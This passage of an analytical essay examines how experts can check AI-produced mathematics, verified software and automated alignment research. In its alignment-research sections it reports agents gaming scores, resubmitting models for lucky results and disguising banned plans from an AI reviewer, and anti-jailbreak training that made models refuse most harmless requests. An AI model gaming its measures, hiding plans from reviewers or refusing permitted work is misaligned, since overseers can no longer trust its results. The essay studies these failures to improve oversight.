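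Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution, while the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review. Much of the controversy was about credit. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

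A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formal Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

This mismatch hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, because a correct formal statement and an accepted proof are enough even if the paper is nonsense. It matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere, because they will read the paper, whose argument nobody has formally checked. The same would apply to safety work. An engineer could rely on a verified program without understanding the proof, but a researcher trying to learn why a training method works would need an accurate explanation.

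OpenAI's next big claim was harder to check. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics. Proving this is part of another Clay problem. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof, saying they wanted to be convinced it was correct first. After about a month they released it anyway because of the controversy over keeping it secret. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of hype in physics, wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that in assessing the main material, the committee mostly checked whether the Lean version matched the prose claims. He called its assessments of the rest highly incomplete.

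Even the part of the job that a proof assistant leaves to people took several experts weeks, though they presumably had other work and published more than one assessment. Prime numbers have a standard definition that thousands of people have used, but for a physical theory, people first have to decide what it would mean for the theory to exist, and then judge whether a long chain of new definitions captures that meaning.

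Woit also argued that OpenAI's description greatly overstated the mathematical result. OpenAI presented part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, but Woit found no Higgs field in it, which the Standard Model requires. He looked through the material without studying it in full, and his tone is hostile. But if he is right, OpenAI gave a false description of a formally correct theorem, and a reader who checked only the Lean output would have missed the problem.

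### 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's screening of open problems gives some idea of how often answers miss the intended question. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues described running an AI system on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The system first judged its own answers and passed on those it thought might be correct. Human experts then graded them:

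| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate answers passed on to people | 212 |
| Candidates that people could grade clearly | 200 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct for some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem other than the intended one. Often the wording on the site allowed a reading that made the problem easy, and the system found it. A search for anything solvable will tend to find such readings, even if the system isn't deceptive.

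The valid share was therefore 13 out of 200, or 6.5%. A proof assistant would have helped, but only with the wrong proofs:

candidates read per useful answer, without formal proofs = 200 ÷ 13 ≈ 15.4

candidates read per useful answer, if a machine removes the wrong ones = 63 ÷ 13 ≈ 4.8

This assumes that every correct answer could be formalized. Experts would then have had to look at about a third as many candidates, and would have spent less time on each because they could skip the proof. Almost four out of five of those candidates would still have answered the wrong question.

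*From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that five of the 13 were seemingly new solutions, while in the other eight cases a solution already existed in the literature. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since that figure mixes solving problems with finding old solutions, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had already reported published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the result is new, so someone has to search the literature.

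The low valid share is less discouraging because an expert has to check each problem's formal statement only once, however many answers come in. If mathematicians had corrected the 700 statements first, later systems could have made a million attempts at them without adding any statements to check. Each bug report, by contrast, contains a new claim that a maintainer has to understand.

### Reading a proof and reading a statement

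Ordinary refereeing can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computation. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales started a project to formalize the proof and remove the remaining doubt, which his team finished in 2014, after more than a decade.

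Formal proof used to shift work from referees to the people doing the formalizing, and increase it considerably. AI has changed this. OpenAI says that finding the Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. This required a lot of computing, with around 10,000 agents running at once during the search, but plans for large amounts of AI labor assume that computing will be plentiful.

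For the time that a reader saves, an earlier release offers a rough comparison. In August, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for their correctness. The written document runs to 249 pages, while noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, counts twelve formal statements to read. Suppose a referee needs one hour per page of the document, or four hours for each formal statement and its definitions. Both are assumptions, and an hour a page is probably fast for research at this level:

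time to referee the prose = 249 × 1 = 249 hours

time to check the statements = 12 × 4 = 48 hours

That is about 25 hours per result for prose and 5 for formal statements. If the October families are similar, the time needed to check one main result in each would be:

156 formalized results × 5 hours = 780 hours

216 unformalized results × 25 hours = 5,400 hours

The unformalized results would take 87% of the experts' time. Formalizing all of them would cut the total by 70%, from 6,180 hours to 1,860. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, and these estimates support his view. Releasing the other manuscripts early may help specialists who want to build on them, but it leaves those specialists with checking that more AI labor could have spared them.

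The saving depends heavily on the figure of four hours per statement. The statement of a theorem about whole numbers might take ten minutes, while Yang–Mills theory evidently took far longer.

### Proving that software meets a specification

Much AI safety work concerns software, and proof assistants can check claims about programs as well as numbers. Someone writes a specification of what the program should do, then proves that the code always does it. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, the proof holds for every input the specification allows. Such a proof for a patch could rule out the failures that Team Atlanta and 1Password found, if the specification covers them.

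The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 11 person-years, or 20 counting the tools and methods the team had to develop, and was about 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of C code. Few projects could put five times as much work into the proof as into the program, and most software has remained unverified.

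AI may remove much of this effort. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed to automate such proofs, 44% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The programs were mostly small, and the models are now more than a year old. If AI can formalize a major theorem in 17 hours, it can probably write proofs on the scale of seL4 now or will be able to soon.

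But people would still have to read the specification, which can be long. The most abstract description of what seL4 should do had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. The team later proved broader security properties, including that one program can't change another's data without permission. These are much closer to what users care about, but the reader still needs to understand the definitions behind them.

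A short specification can also leave out something obvious. Someone who wants a compression program might require that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this requirement. A person would notice that the files hadn't shrunk. But if the specification for an encryption program doesn't mention running time, a verified program could leak its key through small timing differences, and a person might not notice.

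Formal verification still protects against hidden harm better than ordinary review does. A dishonest AI can hide a back door only where the specification or an assumption behind the proof leaves room for one, rather than anywhere in the code. The original seL4 proof, for instance, assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Reviewers can examine such assumptions before they receive any code, and need to re-examine them only when they change.

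### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to what AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a method with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

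The argument for using proofs is that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but they can't show that it will behave well in situations nobody tried, especially if it can recognize a test. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, so even an untrusted system could write it. Building a world model would take an enormous amount of work, but AI could do much of that too, with people auditing the result.

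For review throughput, the main attraction is that one audit could cover many outputs:

expert hours per output = *S* ÷ *n* + *q*

The expert time needed per output is *S*/*n* + *q*, where *S* is the time it takes to review the specification and world model, *n* is the number of outputs they cover before they need another review, and *q* is the time spent on any checking each output still needs. Suppose the review takes 5,000 hours and *q* is zero. If the review covers 10,000 outputs, each output needs half an hour of expert time. If the world changes enough that the model needs a full new review after 100 outputs, each output needs 50 hours, and people might do better to review the outputs directly.

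In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof concerns only symbols, and guarantees something about the world only as far as the model it relies on is accurate. He argued that for the harms people worry about most, nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond current biology. Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough.

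Supporters can reply that the model needn't describe everything. An engineer who doesn't know the exact load on a bridge can design for the worst plausible load. Developers can likewise build a world model that covers a range of possibilities and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. This works best where people already have good models and can state what must not happen, as with a power grid that has to stay within known limits. But a cautious model will rule out many safe actions, and for an open-ended task such as advising a government, it might rule out nearly every action.

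Dickson's objection is strong against a general guarantee of safety, but weaker against verified controllers for particular machines. The Erdős results are a warning even for those controllers. The wording of those problems had been public for mathematicians to read, yet an AI system still found 50 correct answers that missed the point. A capable system searching for any plan that provably meets a safety specification could exploit gaps in the specification in the same way. An expert who sees a disappointing answer to a mathematical problem can correct the statement, but a gap in a safety specification might become apparent only after someone had carried out the plan.

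## Judging AI-run alignment research

A mathematician can check a proof against a statement agreed in advance, but most alignment research has no such statement. If a researcher claims that a training method makes a model more honest, or that a test would expose a hidden goal, experts have to judge the experiments and the reasoning. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to avoid relying on such judgment by choosing alignment problems where a computer could score every result. Another group, led from Princeton University, gave AI agents open research questions and had experts read the resulting papers.

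### An automatic score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it what the weak model considers good answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system more capable than its supervisors. If the strong model merely copies the weak one, it also learns the weak model's mistakes. Ideally, it would work out what the examples were meant to teach and do better than the weak model.

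The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (student's best possible performance − teacher's performance)

For example, suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on the true answers. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75.

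Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each could run code, use a shared forum, and get a PGR for every idea from a server. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents worked about seven times as many hours as the two people, who put in 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days. The result is therefore weak evidence of who does better research per hour, though a plan built on AI labor would also use many cheap agent hours.

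The server matters most for review because it showed whether an agent's idea had raised the score without anyone having to read the idea. A maintainer has to read a bug report to judge it. When an idea scored low, the agent moved on, having used some computing but no expert time. A low share of valid submissions therefore matters much less when a machine can reject the bad ones.

However, people still had to check how the agents got their scores. On math tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task where the strong model was supposed to predict whether code was correct, an agent realized it could run the code against some tests and read off the result. Neither trick gave evidence about learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and concluded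 that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

The best method, which had scored 0.97, also worked less well on other tasks. It scored 0.94 on math problems the agents hadn't seen and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, with a simple scoring method, so the result is only weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. But anyone who wanted to use the best method on a real product would have needed that further test.

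A bigger problem with relying on PGR is that calculating it requires the true answers to the questions. The researchers had those answers, but nobody does when people supervise a system that really knows more than they do.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical post on the experiment, repeats co-author Leike's 2022 argument that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment. Anthropic suggests in its own summary that if agents can try huge numbers of ideas, the bottleneck could become evaluation, which means setting up experiments well enough that people can trust the results.

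### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training).

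For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before any results existed. Another AI system checked the code against the rules and the paper. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

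A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on just one. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 1% of the gaps gets about 14%, while an ordinary average would give it 37%. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

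For all ten failures, the winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. They mostly still worked in longer conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke the bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

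Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could build on it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements per failure, which makes it look better than it is. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have had stronger ideas than the people in the study, and more time and reason to develop them.

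If the agents' attempts were spread evenly over 48 hours, they made about 20 in the first 6.4 hours, so they took around 20 scored attempts to beat the best of about four human ideas for each failure. A person with 20 scored attempts might have improved a great deal too.

A second test of human expertise leaves less room for other explanations. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For problems like these, experts seem to add little by suggesting research directions, though they may add much more by deciding what to measure.

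### Checking the benchmarks

The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods, more than the researchers could have checked one by one. They checked the benchmarks by hand instead. For each candidate benchmark, they inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the test really provoked the behavior in question. With four to six benchmarks per failure, including the hidden one, that makes 40 to 60 in total. Assuming 3 minutes for each inspected item and 4 hours to review a method properly:

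items inspected = 40 to 60 benchmarks × 50 = 2,000 to 3,000

time to inspect them = 2,000 to 3,000 × 3 minutes = 100 to 150 hours

time to review every method = 1,601 × 4 ≈ 6,400 hours

On these assumptions, checking the benchmarks took about 2% of the time that checking the methods would have taken, and later runs can reuse the benchmarks. This estimate leaves out designing the system and inspecting benchmarks that the team rejected. A formal statement in mathematics saves time in the same way, but a benchmark is much looser because it contains a few hundred examples of a behavior and no definition that covers every case.

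The team tested how much this matters by letting some agents optimize a single benchmark. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is reading, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for. On two others meant to measure the same weakness, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). On jailbreaks, three teams of agents each optimized a different benchmark. All three improved their scores, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

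Some methods for preventing jailbreaks simply made the model refuse more. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything does very well on a test of refusing harmful requests. The researchers had foreseen this and set a minimum rate of compliance with harmless requests, but an automatic score can only penalize side effects that somebody thought to measure.

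Even the side effects that were measured got past the check to some extent. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They passed because, with only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. People should decide whether reducing deception is worth a 10-point loss in following instructions, but the scoring method had already settled that without their input.

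Beyond some point, higher scores also stopped predicting better behavior. The team audited four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Four methods for each of the two failures are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that much of the later optimization may have improved safety very little.

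Cheating seems to have been rare. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In some others, they disguised a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since the monitor, the reviewer and the agents were all Claude models and may overlook the same things. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

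In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much more encouraging than April's failure at production scale. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, and the earlier single-benchmark experiments are a reason to test the model on something else.

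The title of Anthropic's blog post on the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the most important qualification in the paper's title, "well-characterized". The approach requires someone to have already noticed a failure, described it and built several good tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work with when a failure is new, or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to have written a benchmark.

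### Two papers and their expert judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied research that can't be scored automatically. They had AI agents try to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agents didn't see the papers. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

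Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two research questions, with $3,000 for model fees and additional computing for experiments. The first was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build a detector that sounds an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

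The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people who stepped in only fixed a fault in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Even so, the original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
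|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, called its choice of experiments bizarre. The agent had picked its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text full of words typical of those traits, then measured the traits largely by counting such words, so a high count might mean very little. It had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five.

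The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He knew from his own work that those signals don't work, so the experiments were probably right, but the conclusion was far too broad.

Both reviewers also complained about the writing. Nguyen found it impossible to tell quickly what was important, and Africa said the heavy hedging often hid what the agent had done. This slows review, because a reader who can't find the main claim has to read everything. Africa thought it was significant that training a model to adopt only the style of a misbehaving one didn't make it misbehave more broadly. A reviewer less familiar with the subject might have dismissed this result along with the rest of the paper.

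Kirgis and colleagues don't say exactly how long the reviews took. They write that they studied only two papers because this kind of grading requires experts on the question and "days on the review". At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, a review lasting two working days would cost $2,400. The agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budget, so judging a paper probably cost more than the model fees for writing it, though those fees don't include computing for the experiments.

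The sample is tiny. Even if AI agents produced acceptable papers 78% of the time, two rejections would still happen in about one case in 20. Kirgis and colleagues reran the question about the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same faults, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they point out. But the team has published the reviews, and the criticisms are specific enough for readers to see why the papers failed.

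There is good reason to avoid ordinary peer review when judging AI-run alignment research. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A plan that relied on one hurried reviewer per result would have the same inconsistency, and assigning more reviewers to each result would mean reviewing fewer results.

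The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts, and the agent's own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. This suggests that AI could screen out weak papers before a person sees them. But the agent's reviewer may simply reject everything, since neither paper was good enough to test whether it would recognize a good one. The agents mostly responded to the objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better idea.

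### Which research people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offered a way to understand these different results a year earlier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts alignment research by how people judge it and argues that some kinds are much easier to evaluate than others.

Carlsmith calls the easiest kind of research to judge "number go up", where the question is whether a clear, quantitative measure improved. Both of Anthropic's studies are examples. What he calls normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. Biologists and physicists can't settle these with a single number, but they can run another experiment, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith also includes mathematics in normal science because its methods of checking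 are so strong. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied belong in this group.

He is most worried about conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people have to rely on thinking about the argument. His main examples from outside AI are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where experts often disagree for generations. An example in alignment might be whether a system that behaves well in every test would still do so once it was powerful enough to resist correction. Nobody can test this safely. An AI system could write a hundred-page argument about it, and good experts might disagree about whether the argument works.

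Carlsmith sees three ways evaluation can go wrong even if an AI system has no hidden aims. The system might produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, it might cheat on the measure, or people might not know how to judge the output. The agents in both Anthropic studies cheated on the measure, and people or monitors caught at least some of it because there were rules to break. It is much harder to say what would count as cheating in a conceptual argument. Readers can usually check an objection that somebody has raised, but they have no similar way to check whether the argument has missed something.

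He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it, and people rely on both. A manager who can find a colleague's honest mistakes may be unable to find bugs the colleague hid on purpose, but can still accept the work because they have good reason to trust the colleague. That reason is often missing with AI systems, so the reviewer has to get more assurance from the work itself.

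Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He would start with the kinds that experiments can test, and use that work to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. He also expects a lot of money and effort to go into making AI output trustworthy, because many industries need it. But a company that loses a training run by misjudging research on making models more capable can try again, whereas it might not get another try if it misjudges the evidence that a very powerful system is safe.

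Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this last worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't aligned. They expect these errors to be systematic, because alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI and cases where everyone knows the research has failed.

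The study by Kirgis and colleagues is only weak evidence on this. The agent's overconfident conclusion about the alarm could have misled a developer, but both the expert and the AI reviewer caught it. An error that everybody missed wouldn't appear in a study like this. Neither this study nor Anthropic's tested purely conceptual research, where Carlsmith expects evaluation to be weakest.

### Is checking easier than producing?

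Leike's plan for automated alignment research depends on his view that evaluating such work is easier than producing it. The April experiment he co-authored fits this view. Researchers who had scored only 0.23 could see immediately that the agents' score of 0.97 was better, and they could understand how the agents had achieved it. But the researchers had chosen the problem because it had a single objective measure, and they had the true answers.

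In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that when people hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves, it goes badly by default, because they can't tell good work from bad. In the comments, he described how his uncle hired someone to write a customer-tracking app for his septic business, and the app was a mess. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can notice a slow, buggy app without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to pick a competent developer.

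Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves too much, since people delegate thinking all the time and most office jobs consist of delegated thinking. No one person could design an iPhone, he said, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, certainly couldn't, yet the phones work. Wentworth answered that successful delegation usually involves a standardized product or a manager who could have done each piece. He thought that Steve Jobs basically could have done this at Apple, and that his absence shows in what the company has made since. Wentworth's claim seems too strong, since plenty of organizations make good products under people who couldn't do most of the engineering, and one can always call a product suboptimal after the fact.

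A commenter called DirectedEvolution offered a better explanation of when delegation works. Someone without expertise can delegate a problem if they can recognize success and offer a reward for it. President Kennedy, for example, couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but he could see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. The commenter also accepted that alignment currently has no such test, and that bad solutions can look convincing.

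The August study comes close to meeting this condition. The benchmarks defined success clearly enough that the agents could search without guidance, and human ideas for where to start didn't help. That counts against Wentworth's view, at least for measurable failures. But the single-benchmark runs also produced high scores, and someone who judged by the score alone would have accepted a model that was no harder to attack in other ways, or one that refused to help anybody. It took people who understood the failure to see that several different tests were necessary. Wentworth advised people to learn more about alignment themselves so that they can verify more, and designing good tests is a large part of verification.

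The reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected give some support to both Paulson and Wentworth. The original authors had worked on their questions for months and could judge an answer in days, so checking an answer was much easier than producing one. They were also the people best able to do the work themselves, as Wentworth would want. Nguyen, for example, could tell which part of the agent's negative result to believe because he had tried those signals. The study can't show how well a reviewer without this experience would have done, which is the case that Paulson and Wentworth disagree about. The AI reviewers were in much the same position as Wentworth's uncle. They could tell that the papers weren't good enough, but this didn't lead the agents to write better ones.

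How much time experts gain also depends on the valid share. Suppose a paper takes experts 100 working days to produce and three to judge, which is roughly what "months" and "days" suggest, and that AI does everything except the judging:

| Valid share (assumed) | Expert days per valid paper | Speed-up over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 33 times |
| 30% | 10 | 10 times |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3 times |
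| 3% | 100 | none |

Leike could therefore be right that checking is far easier, yet experts could still gain nothing if only one paper in 33 were good. Three days may also be too short, because both papers that Africa and Nguyen judged had obvious faults. A paper that people might rely on to keep a powerful system safe would deserve a much longer search for faults.

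## Methods that let reviewers clear more work

Reviewers can clear more work if each check takes less time or if more of what they check is good. Submitters can include better evidence with each artifact, someone else can filter out bad artifacts first, and an AI system can help reviewers judge them. Experts can also read only a sample. Most published experience comes from security reports, where the shortage of reviewers has been felt longest.

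### Evidence that arrives with the report

A proof of concept is a runnable demonstration that triggers a flaw. Without one, the maintainer has to work out from the description how to make the program fail, which can take hours. A good proof of concept moves that work to the sender, who may be using an AI agent with plenty of time, and the maintainer only has to run it and watch the result.

In May 2026, GitHub tightened its bug bounty rules in this direction. *Raising the bar* requires a working proof of concept that demonstrates what an attacker could achieve, and a report that only describes what a flaw "could lead to" is incomplete. Senders may use AI, but they must check its output themselves and read the list of findings GitHub doesn't accept. GitHub closes reports of findings on that list, which can lower the sender's standing on HackerOne. GitHub also wants reports to contain only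 a short summary, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a statement of its impact, which would address Stenberg's complaint about reports that run to hundreds of lines.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their servers. In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), CNCF goes further than GitHub's rule. It asks people who find bugs to test a full proof of concept, write and test an example fix, and have a person read everything before filing. Reports without a proof of concept get low priority. CNCF also asks finders to give their scanner the project's threat model, a document that states which attacks the project tries to prevent and which it leaves to its users.

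CNCF's contributors had already seen proofs of concept that didn't demonstrate a real vulnerability. Some didn't compile. Others were only unit tests, which call one function directly and don't show that an attacker could reach it through the running application. In the most misleading kind, the AI model writes a program similar to the one under attack, or copies some of its code, and exploits that instead. The proof of concept runs perfectly, but CNCF treats it as a hint that the real application is not vulnerable. A maintainer therefore has to check what a proof of concept attacks before trusting it.

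Neither GitHub nor CNCF gives figures for the time saved, so the size of the effect is a guess. Suppose a report takes 4 hours to assess, including 1.5 hours to reproduce the flaw. If a proof of concept cuts reproduction to 10 minutes, the assessment takes about 2.7 hours, and the same people can handle 1.5 times as many reports. That would help, but even instant reproduction would leave 2.5 hours of work. At curl, maintainers spend most of the time deciding whether a real bug could hurt anyone, and reproducing a crash doesn't settle that. GitHub's requirement to demonstrate impact addresses this problem more directly than a requirement for any working demonstration would.

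Strictly requiring a proof of concept also delays review of real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as one that appears only when two events happen within a millisecond of each other. The requirement will probably also become less useful as a filter. A proof of concept used to be evidence that somebody had spent an afternoon on the report, but an agent can now produce one for every bug it finds, including the trivial ones.

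Candidate fixes save less work than they seem to, because a maintainer still has to review each one, as Team Atlanta's results showed. They can help a maintainer see what the sender thinks the problem is, but CNCF expects maintainers to produce better patches themselves, since they know the code and can direct the model.

### Filtering before the scarce expert

A filter is any cheaper check that comes before the expert's. It might be a script, an AI system or a less specialized engineer. Suppose an AI scan produces 10,000 findings, of which 20% are valid, and the filter passes 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones:

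valid findings passed = 2,000 × 90% = 1,800

invalid findings passed = 8,000 × 10% = 800

findings that reach people = 1,800 + 800 = 2,600

valid share after the filter = 1,800 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 69%

valid findings lost = 2,000 − 1,800 = 200

Experts need 4 hours to check each artifact, so the whole pile would take them 40,000 hours, while the filtered pile takes 10,400. The team of 20 in the first section can check 5,000 artifacts a year. It would find 1,000 valid ones in a year without the filter, but finds 1,800 in about half a year with it.

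The 200 lost findings may not be a random tenth of the valid ones. A filter that discards whatever it can't reproduce will mostly lose flaws that are hard to trigger, and some of these could be serious. Experts can estimate the loss by reading a random sample of the rejects. Here the filter rejects 7,400 findings, of which 2.7% are valid, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight valid findings. Reading it would take 1,200 hours, adding 12% to the 10,400 hours, which seems worthwhile to learn what the filter discards.

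The same filter works less well when fewer findings are valid. If only 2% of the 10,000 findings are valid, it passes 180 valid and 980 invalid ones, so experts still spend most of their time on invalid findings. In that case, the pass rate for invalid findings matters far more than the pass rate for valid ones.

In November, Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) presented Codename MDASH, a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tested filtering. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes the steps. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a fix for each before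 anyone contacted the maintainers. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

The manual checking took about two days per project on average. If that means two days of one person's time:

hours per report = 6 projects × 16 hours ÷ 99 ≈ 1.0

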